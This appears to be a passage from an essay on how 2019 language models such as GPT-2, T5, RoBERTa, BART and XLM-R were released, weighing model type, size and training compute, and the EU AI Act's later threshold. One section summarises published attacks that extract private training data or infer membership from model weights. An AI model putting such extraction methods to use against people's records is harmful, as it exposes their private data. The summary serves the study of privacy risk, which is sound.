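Google's T5 is the strongest evidence against the view that laboratories withheld models because they could generate text. Colin Raffel, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google released T5, a sequence-to-sequence model like BART, in October 2019, in sizes of up to 11 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues soon cited its record results in both generating and understanding text. When T5 was released, OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, which was about a seventh the size of the largest T5.

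As released, however, T5 was less suited to writing text than GPT-2. In pretraining it learned to fill in the missing pieces of a text, which were usually only a few words long, while BART had to reproduce the whole original. Anyone who wanted T5 to produce articles would have had to fine-tune it first, and few people in 2019 had the hardware to fine-tune a model with 11 billion weights.

Facebook also had left-to-right models in fairseq. In August 2019 it released the models from its entry in WMT19, an annual translation contest. They included English, German and Russian language models trained on news, which Facebook had used to help choose between possible translations. Users could also sample text from these models, much as they would from GPT-2.

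The library also offered an English model by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli with about a billion weights, more than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released that August. Baevski and Auli trained it on news sentences in random order, so its training data contained no connected paragraphs.

It is unclear whether anyone at Google or Facebook considered misuse before these releases. But Facebook evidently had no general rule against publishing models that generate text from left to right.

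### Which models met with caution

The table lists the releases by date. "Size" is the number of weights in the largest version.

| Model | Size | Date in 2019 | Published | Held back | Stated reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | May to September | Code and smaller models, later all | Largest model, until September | Defenders need the model |
| Hugging Face's GPT-2 | Not given | May | Chatbot demonstration | Large model | Ethical concerns |
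| Leahy's GPT-2 copy | 1.5 billion | June | Essays about the decision | Weights | Discussions with researchers |
| HAIM (AI21) | Not given | August | 345-million version | Anything larger | Matched public models |
| NVIDIA's GPT-2 | 8.3 billion | August | Code | Weights, apparently | None known |
| Gokaslan and Cohen's GPT-2 copy | 1.5 billion | August | Weights | Nothing known | To show that it was feasible |
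| Facebook's models in fairseq | About 1 billion | By August | Weights and code | Nothing known | None known |
| CTRL (Salesforce) | 1.63 billion | September | All trained models | Nothing known | Openness and replicability |
| T5 (Google) | 11 billion | October | Weights and code | Nothing known | To help other researchers |
| DialoGPT (Microsoft) | 762 million | November | Weights and training code | Decoder | Toxic outputs |

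Nine of the ten models generate text from left to right. Developers withheld the weights of five of these, at least for a time, and Microsoft withheld a decoder. Developers were far less cautious with BERT and RoBERTa, so the ability to write seems to have mattered. But it was not enough by itself to make developers withhold a model. Salesforce, Facebook and the Brown students published left-to-right models in full, and Google and Facebook did the same with T5 and BART, which can also write.

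The table probably makes caution look more common than it was. Six of its rows come from a passage in which Solaiman and colleagues described how other researchers had responded to the risks. They would have had little reason to include a laboratory that released a generator without thinking about misuse, and the passage omits both T5 and Facebook's models in fairseq.

Model size does not explain these release decisions well. Irene Solaiman later found in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had generally been fairly open, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially at large companies. But in 2019 developers were already withholding models with 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest model in the table that anyone could download came from Google.

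I think involvement in the argument over GPT-2 is a better explanation. Zellers wrote that OpenAI's experiment had partly inspired his own restrictions, Leahy gave up his plan after talking to people, and AI21 compared its model with GPT-2 and Grover. In its report, OpenAI thanks Zellers, Leahy, Gokaslan, Cohen, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Lav Varshney, one of CTRL's creators, for comments on drafts. OpenAI may have sought out people who were already worried. Taking part also didn't lead everyone to the same decision, since Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy and Salesforce released CTRL in full. But they all explained their choices in public, while perhaps nobody asked for an explanation when a language model was released as one component of a translation system.

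## Whether the three models were seen as a different hazard

Laboratories were more cautious with text generators than with encoders in 2019, but that does not show what anyone thought about encoders. A researcher would have published RoBERTa without a warning whether they had judged it harmless or never considered the matter. OpenAI came closest to stating a view on encoders, in a passage about detecting machine-written text.

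### What OpenAI wrote about encoders

When Solaiman and colleagues introduced OpenAI's detector in November, they described RoBERTa as "masked and nongenerative". They wrote that using the words on both sides of a given word can make a model more powerful for detection "while being less relevant to generation". They added in a footnote that models that do not write from left to right can also generate text, but typically do it worse.

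In these remarks, OpenAI was explaining why RoBERTa had beaten a GPT-2 of equal size at recognising GPT-2's text. It did not argue that encoders are safer to publish, though readers could easily infer this, since every misuse OpenAI had feared in February required fluent text in large quantities.

Elsewhere in the November report, Solaiman and colleagues mostly described encoders as useful tools. They listed the analysis of biomedical literature among the benefits of language models, citing SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and they included sentiment classifiers among the ordinary uses. None of their examples of misuse requires a classifier. The one risk they attached to an encoder was that publishing the detector might help people evade it, which is a risk only because other people have generators. They did not consider that a government might use a classifier to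 look for dissent, as it could with XLM-R.

They did suggest comparing the dangers of two models by measuring how much time and expertise a person needs to produce a given amount of text of a given quality, with and without each model. They thought it was unclear how to do this for models with different strengths, especially after fine-tuning. RoBERTa would have scored close to zero in July 2019, because a spammer could already download a GPT-2 of the same size that wrote fluently straight away. A classifier used for censorship would score zero, however much harm it did, because the test measures only how much a model helps someone produce text.

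In August, OpenAI had referred to "powerful generative models" and then warned that the problems of large models would grow over time, without separating the type of model from its size. In the same post, it mentioned that DeepMind had discussed publication norms for generative models, and that researchers at the Thoughtful Technology Project and the University of Cambridge had written about the malicious use of synthetic media, meaning text, images and sound made by machines. All of them were discussing what models produce, which leaves out encoders, but this does not mean they judged encoders to be safe.

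### Nothing about BART's type

BART is hard to classify under any rule based on model type, because it reads one text in order to write another. OpenAI's August post came out before BART, and Solaiman and colleagues published their report only a week or so after Facebook's paper, so they had little time to respond to it. But sequence-to-sequence models had existed for years, mostly as translation systems, and the main text of OpenAI's report does not discuss them as a category. Solaiman and colleagues came closest when they cited work on chatbots at Stanford and Facebook as a sign that people were gaining more control over what machines write. The chatbot in that work was a sequence-to-sequence model, though they did not mention this.

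Lewis and colleagues blamed BERT's weakness at writing on the way it predicts missing tokens, and they put "Natural Language Generation" in the title of their own paper. They presented BART's ability to write as a reason to prefer it, but did not ask whether a model that writes well calls for more care than one that does not.

OpenAI's footnote distinguishes models that generate text one token at a time, each token depending on the last, from models that do not. BART's decoder is of the first kind, so by OpenAI's distinction BART belongs with GPT-2. Nobody at either company seems to have drawn that conclusion in these documents, and it would hardly have mattered by the time BART's weights appeared, because OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that same month.

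### Size as a rival explanation

Facebook might have released its models without hesitation because they were small. The table compares the larger version of each with the largest GPT-2 then publicly available for download. The months come from Facebook AI Research's release list.

| Model | Weights | Released in 2019 | Largest public GPT-2 | Size relative to that GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 355 million | July | 355 million | Equal |
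| BART | 400 million | November | 774 million, or 1.5 billion from 5 November | About a half, or about a quarter |
| XLM-R | 550 million | November | 1.5 billion | Just over a third |

Lewis and colleagues list BART's size on their download page. The first XLM-R files had 560 million weights according to PyText, while Conneau and colleagues give 550 million in their paper. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

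None of the three was larger than the largest public GPT-2. RoBERTa was the same size as the version OpenAI released in May because both networks have 24 layers, represent each token with 1,024 numbers, and use GPT-2's vocabulary. They differ in their training text and how long they trained, but the main difference is that only RoBERTa lets each position use the words to its right. The two are therefore very well suited to comparing the risks of models that interpret text with the risks of models that generate it.

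The comparison cannot show whether Facebook saw its models as a different hazard, because by July the GPT-2 model in this pair had been public for about two months. A laboratory would have released RoBERTa and XLM-R whether it worried only about generators, only about models bigger than those already available, or about nothing. Only BART, which Facebook released just as routinely, is evidence against a worry about generators alone.

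BERT offers a cleaner comparison because it was already public while OpenAI withheld a GPT-2 of about the same size, and GPT-2's ability to write could explain why the two were treated differently. But OpenAI never had to decide whether to release BERT, because another company had done so months earlier. OpenAI's silence on BERT is therefore weaker evidence than a decision to publish its own encoder would have been.

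Facebook's other models are more informative about Facebook. One is Baevski and Auli's billion-weight model, which writes from left to right. Its download page has no date, but Facebook's engineers number the proposed changes to their code, and change number 577 added this model. A log of fairseq (2019) shows them adding number 698 in early May, so the model probably went online in the spring. The largest public GPT-2 then had 124 million weights or, at the very end of that period, 355 million. If that date is right, Facebook published a left-to-right model about three to eight times as large as any OpenAI had released, during the argument over GPT-2.

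This makes it unlikely that Facebook was using GPT-2's public size as a limit. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model's training on shuffled sentences would have made it bad at writing news articles, and the researchers may never have thought of it as similar to GPT-2.

In April 2020, according to a later copy of fairseq's *Releases*, Facebook published Megatron-11b, a left-to-right model with 11 billion weights, about seven times as many as the largest GPT-2. By then GPT-2 had been fully public for five months and Google had published a T5 of the same size, so a cautious laboratory might also have released such a model.

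The only evidence to the contrary is that Facebook apparently did not release the large news generator from its detection study, though caution may not have been the reason.

Neither a model's type nor its size seems to have determined whether Facebook released it. More likely, researchers simply published the models that went with their papers by default, and nobody gave them a reason not to.

### Counting the computation

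A model's size can be measured by its number of weights or by the amount of computation used to train it. Regulators now tend to use the second measure, by which RoBERTa was at least as large as GPT-2.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Running the network forward takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. With N weights and D tokens, the total is

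C ≈ 6 × N × D

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa for 500,000 steps on batches of about 8,000 sequences, each up to 512 tokens long. Taking "8K" to mean 8,192, the usual round number in computing, gives

D = 500,000 × 8,192 × 512 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

C ≈ 6 × 355 million × 2.1 trillion ≈ 4.5 × 10²¹ operations

The tokens here include repeats, since the model passed over its 160GB of text many times.

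OpenAI did not publish how long it trained GPT-2, so outsiders cannot calculate its training compute with confidence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, listed about 4 × 10²¹ operations in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), using estimates from Epoch AI. That would mean training on about 440 billion tokens. Judging by the size of the students' imitation, GPT-2's training text probably came to nine or ten billion tokens, so OpenAI would have gone through it about 45 times. With only 20 passes, the total would be about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations.

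Grover provides a check because it has the same design and size as the largest GPT-2, and its creators did describe its training. They ran 800,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for which the same formula gives about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations. This does not prove anything about GPT-2, but it shows that a figure of this size was normal for such a model in 2019.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
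|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Not published | About 2 to 4 × 10²¹ |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 2.1 trillion | 4.5 × 10²¹ |
| BART | 400 million | 2.1 trillion | 5 × 10²¹ |
| XLM-R | 550 million | 6.3 trillion | 1.3 to 2.1 × 10²² |

The figures for BART and XLM-R assume sequences of 512 tokens, as for RoBERTa. BART's figure is also rough because each half of the model processes a different version of the text, but the two halves together come to about the same total.

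The compute estimate for XLM-R is a range because of the model's large vocabulary. Almost half of its weights are in a table with one row for each of its 250,000 tokens. Looking up a row takes no multiplication, and the network uses the full table only when it predicts a hidden token. Leaving out most of the table's computation lowers the estimate from 2.1 × 10²² to about 1.3 × 10²². The correction is minor for RoBERTa, whose table is much smaller.

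XLM-R took several times as much computation to train as GPT-2, although it had about a third as many weights. Ranking the models by computation would have put XLM-R well above GPT-2, which OpenAI had released over nine months, but nobody at OpenAI or Facebook ranked them that way in the documents discussed here. OpenAI cared about the number of weights because larger versions of GPT-2 wrote more reliably. Training a model to fill in blanks does not have the same effect, even with a great deal of computation.

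### Getting an encoder to write

The case for treating encoders differently depends on them being bad at generating text, and OpenAI had already conceded in a footnote that this was a matter of degree. People had been trying to generate text with masked models since before the GPT-2 announcement.

In *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (February 2019), Alex Wang and Kyunghyun Cho proposed using Gibbs sampling to generate text with BERT. Their program starts with a row of blanks and picks a position. BERT computes the probability of each token at that position given the rest of the row, and the program draws a token from those probabilities. It then moves to another position, blanks out whatever is there, and draws again. After enough rounds, the row usually settles into something like a sentence.

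It fixes the fault that produced "New Angeles" in the earlier example. If the program draws "New" for the first blank, BERT's prediction for the second blank depends on that word, so "York" follows. But once the row contains "New York", the program can't reach "Los Angeles" without starting again from blanks, because it changes one word at a time and neither "Los York" nor "New Angeles" has any probability. Real sentences are less rigid, though the program can still get stuck near its first version.

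Wang and Cho compared the results with text from the original GPT. BERT's sentences were more varied and slightly worse. They also made a mathematical claim that Cho later withdrew. They had treated BERT's answers as if a single consistent probability distribution lay behind them. For two words, that would require

p(x₁ | x₂) · p(x₂) = p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₁)

Both sides equal the probability of the pair. Masked training does not force BERT's separate guesses to be consistent in this way, so there is no guarantee about what the procedure samples from. It still produces sentences, but there is less theoretical reason to expect good ones.

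The method is also slow, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants a million spam messages. Writing 100 tokens with five visits to each position takes 500 runs of the whole network. GPT-2 needs 100 runs and can reuse most of the work from one token to the next.

In September 2019, between the releases of RoBERTa and BART, Facebook AI Research released code for several methods of generating text out of order. One of them, Mask-Predict, was by Marjan Ghazvininejad and three colleagues, all four of whom also worked on BART. Their model predicts every word of a translation at once, then masks the words it gave the lowest probability and predicts those again, for a fixed number of rounds. It came within about one point of an ordinary left-to-right translator on BLEU, a standard score for translations, and was considerably faster. People at Facebook therefore knew that a masked model could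 generate text, though the researchers trained Mask-Predict for translation from the beginning, so its results don't show what RoBERTa's weights could do.

### Encoders as parts of generators

A more practical way to write with an encoder is to pair it with a decoder. Before BART, the best summariser on XSum was a system by Liu and Lapata that used BERT to read the article and a newly trained decoder to write the summary. In Lewis and colleagues' paper, an older system with no pretrained model scored 29.7 on the most basic version of ROUGE, Liu and Lapata's scored 38.8, and BART scored 45.1. BERT was the main change between the first two systems, though other improvements may account for part of the gain.

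UniLM, another system from 2019, started with BERT. Further training sometimes hid everything to the right of each word, so that the same network learned to write as well as read. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Checkpoints for Sequence Generation Tasks* (2020), Rothe, Narayan and Severyn built systems that write directly from published weights, using BERT, GPT-2 and Facebook's RoBERTa encoder as starting points for both halves of a sequence-to-sequence model. They set new records in translation and summarisation.

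Lewis and colleagues also fine-tuned several small models for writing tasks and compared them. They had the masked model predict the output from left to right. Its perplexities imply that it gave correct tokens 7% to 14% less probability than a model trained from left to right from the start. On long answers to open questions, the task closest to free writing, it gave them only about 2% less than BART did.

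That gap is smaller than the word "nongenerative" suggests. The disadvantage accumulates over a long text, and low perplexity does not guarantee convincing text. The models were also small, and the experiment gave them thousands of examples of the task. But a competent team with a reason to turn an encoder into a text generator could have done it in 2019. The main obstacle was the lack of a reason, since GPT-2 already produced good text and was free to download.

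### Masked models that write well

Since then the gap has narrowed further. Current text diffusion is close to masked language modelling, with one important change. BERT's training hides 15% of the tokens, so most of the text is always visible. A masked diffusion model trains on texts with anything from almost none to all of their tokens hidden, so it is also trained for the hardest part of writing, starting with no text. To write, it fills in some of the hidden tokens, keeps them, and repeats until none are left.

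In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA, a model of this kind with eight billion weights, and reported results competitive with Llama 3, Meta's left-to-right model of the same size. LLaDA is not an old encoder, and it used far more computation than any model in the table above, but its results refute the idea that a model has to work from left to right to write well.

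Facebook released XLM-R as a tool for understanding a hundred languages, but other researchers later trained it to generate text. In *Diffusion Language Models Can Perform Many Tasks with Scaling and Instruction-Finetuning* (2023), Ye, Zheng and colleagues started from Facebook's published weights, including the much larger versions from 2021, and continued training them by diffusion. They neither asked for Facebook's permission nor needed it. The resulting models could follow written instructions and produce answers, although they struggled with reasoning.

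The conversion of XLM-R into a text generator weakens any argument for publishing encoders that is based on what they can do on the day of release. It does not show that releasing XLM-R was a mistake, because many better text generators were available by 2023 and the converted model added little to what a spammer could do. The difference between models that read text and models that write it mattered in 2019 because conversion took skill and effort and because the alternatives were free. A laboratory that relied on this difference would have depended on both conditions.

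### Getting the training text back out

A model's weights can also expose its training text, a risk separate from fake news. After the 2019 releases, researchers found that this risk, too, differs between generators and encoders.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the largest GPT-2 model. They used it to generate hundreds of thousands of passages and looked for those to which it assigned suspiciously high probability compared, for instance, with a smaller model or with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. They checked 1,800 of the most suspicious passages and found that 604 were copies of training text, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the copied text had appeared in only one training document.

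The method requires very little prior knowledge, because GPT-2 generates the candidates and the attacker only has to sort them. This is harder with an encoder, which needs most of the text as input. To find someone's phone number, an attacker would have to supply a sentence containing that person's name and hope the encoder filled in the number correctly.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues tried this with medical records in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021). They inserted invented names into hospital notes from which patients' names had been removed, trained BERT on the result, and tested whether they could use the model to link a name to that patient's illness. Their simple methods could not recover anything meaningful. They warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed, and did not conclude that hospitals could safely publish such models.

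The warning was justified, at least for a weaker kind of leak. In 2022, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an attacker who already has a document can tell if it was in an encoder's training data. They compared the probabilities from an encoder trained on medical notes with those from one that had not trained on them. Their attack ranked a training document above one that wasn't in the data 90% of the time, compared with 66% for earlier attacks and 50% for guessing. Learning that a patient's notes were in the data can harm the patient if, for example, the data came from a clinic for one disease.

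Encoders leak training data, but attackers have found it much harder to make them reproduce it word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues found that T5, which was trained to fill in gaps in text, reproduced about a tenth as much of its training text as a left-to-right model of similar size.

For RoBERTa and XLM-R the danger was probably modest, because Facebook trained them mostly on books, news and public web pages. A web page may show someone's address without their consent, but an attacker could usually find it more easily with a search engine. The risk is greater when someone fine-tunes a downloaded encoder on private records and publishes the result. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Conneau and colleagues advised users about this.

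### The European Commission's test

Nobody in 2019 had to classify these models formally, but regulators now do. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide "general-purpose" AI models to meet duties such as documenting how they trained them and adopting a copyright policy. The Act describes these models as able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, which leaves much room for argument about which models qualify.

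The European Commission set out a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The test is indicative, so a model that meets it may not count if it can do only a narrow range of things, and one that doesn't meet it may still count if it is unusually general.

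All three Facebook models fall below the computation threshold. RoBERTa and BART reach about 5% of it, and XLM-R reaches between 13% and 21%. The largest GPT-2, which OpenAI thought too dangerous to publish in February 2019, reaches 4% at most and would need no paperwork under this standard.

The second half of the test would separate GPT-2 and BART from RoBERTa and XLM-R. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in its discussion of detectors, but for a different reason. The Commission was looking for signs that a model can do many things, and it reasoned that a model able to produce language can take on a wider range of tasks. It did not claim that a model that cannot write is harmless. Other parts of the AI Act cover harmful uses of classifiers, whatever model they are built on. For example, a company that uses an encoder to screen job applicants has separate duties because of the screening.

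The phrase "can generate language" is also ambiguous when applied to an encoder. RoBERTa can generate text slowly and rather badly using Wang and Cho's method, and XLM-R can do so after the further training that Ye and colleagues gave it. A definition that includes anything a model might do with enough help would cover almost every language model. But one limited to what the developer trained the model to do would exclude even an encoder with a hundred times RoBERTa's computation until somebody converted it to generate text.

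The computation threshold makes this question unimportant for the 2019 models, but an earlier draft would have made it matter for XLM-R. The draft that the Commission circulated for comment in April 2025 set the threshold at 10²² operations. RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2 would still have been below it, but XLM-R would have been above it, even on the lower estimate. Its status would then have depended on whether a model trained to fill in blanks in a hundred languages counts as one that can write.
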